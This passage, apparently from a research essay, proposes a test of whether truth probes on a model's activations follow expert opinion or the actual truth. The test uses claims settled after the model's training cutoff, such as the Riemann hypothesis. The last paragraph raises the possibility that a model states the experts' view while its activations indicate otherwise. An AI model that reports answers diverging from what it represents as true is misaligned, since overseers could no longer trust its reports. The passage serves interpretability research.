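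The method behind the 95.2% result cannot solve this problem either. Sturgeon and colleagues could look for a separate direction for Darwin's opinions because they had claims that Darwin accepted and modern people know to be false. Doing the same for modern experts' opinions would require false claims that modern experts accept, and nobody can label those claims as false until someone discovers the mistake.

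Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also warn that if researchers' labels differ from what a model has learned, a probe may reproduce the labelling choices instead of what the model represents as true. They mainly mean cases where the model hasn't learned the relevant facts, such as when it has no information about the city of Bissau. The same could happen if a model had somehow come to represent as false a claim that experts wrongly accept. Researchers who shared the experts' error would count the probe's correct reading as a mistake, and might adjust the probe until it no longer gave that reading.

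These studies still rule out some simpler possibilities, such as that the model gives equal weight to every text. Old books contain many confident statements about the aether, so a model that worked this way might accept them. The low scores for such claims suggest that Llama has learned which opinions later writers rejected. We would expect this both from a system that tracks the truth and from one that follows the latest expert opinion.

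### A test on claims that experts got wrong

Separating the two requires claims on which experts were wrong or undecided when a model's training text ended, and which research has since settled. Mathematics already offers two. Experts had generally accepted both the exponential time hypothesis, which an OpenAI system disproved in October 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. In a model whose training text ended before these results, a probe that followed expert opinion would classify both as true. One pair of claims would prove little, but a larger set from several sciences could support a proper test:

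1. Choose a model whose training text researchers can search, such as OLMo 3 or Apertus, and establish when that text ends.
2. Collect claims that were open to revision at that date, and record what experts thought of them from surveys, reviews and textbooks published beforehand.
3. Train a probe on uncontroversial statements, including negated ones, and fix its layer and its threshold for "true" before applying it to any of the collected claims.
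4. Once research has settled the claims, score the probe only on those that experts got wrong or had not decided.

Claims that experts got wrong would separate a probe that follows opinion from one that follows the truth, as the 80 disputed claims did in the earlier example. On undecided claims, a probe that follows opinion would have no accepted opinion to follow, so it would have to guess and would score about 50%. A guessing probe would get 27 or more out of 40 right only about one time in fifty. About half of the claims should have turned out true, because if most were false, a probe that called every unfamiliar claim false could do well. Researchers would also have to check whether later results had leaked into the training text.

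A probe like the one Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built would be better suited to undecided claims because it can label them "neither", which would be reasonable if the evidence really was balanced. An ordinary probe would have to label each claim true or false, and the label might depend on wording or on how plausible the claim sounded.

A low score would be harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose experts are 90% confident in each of 200 claims, and 20 of the claims turn out to be false. Someone who weighed all the available evidence perfectly might have agreed with the experts every time, and would then be wrong about all 20. Testing only those 20 claims selects the cases in which the evidence was misleading, so a probe could score 0% on them even if the model responds very well to evidence.

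Researchers could partly deal with this by comparing the 20 claims with the 180 that held up. The experts were equally confident in all of them, so a probe that followed expert opinion should score both groups similarly. If it usually gave the 20 lower scores, even while classifying them as true, the model's activations would contain information about the truth that the experts had missed. In 1975, for example, reports of recurring ulcers might have slightly lowered the score for the claim about stress, even though the claim was still classified as true.

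Some existing work has parts of this design. Vintage models offer many claims that experts got wrong, but they are weaker than modern models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after a model's training cutoff as more natural examples of facts it has not learned. Smolin and Wilder asked models to forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They studied whether the models' answers were consistent with one another, not whether they were correct when people's expectations were wrong. The same method could test this if researchers used experiments completed after the model's cutoff and scored those in which human forecasters had expected the opposite result.

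Researchers could also test models whose activations are not public by asking them for probabilities. With access to the activations, they could compare the probabilities a model gives with measurements of its activations on the same claims. Developers often train models to give answers that experts would approve of, so a model might give the experts' opinion when asked while its activations indicated the opposite.
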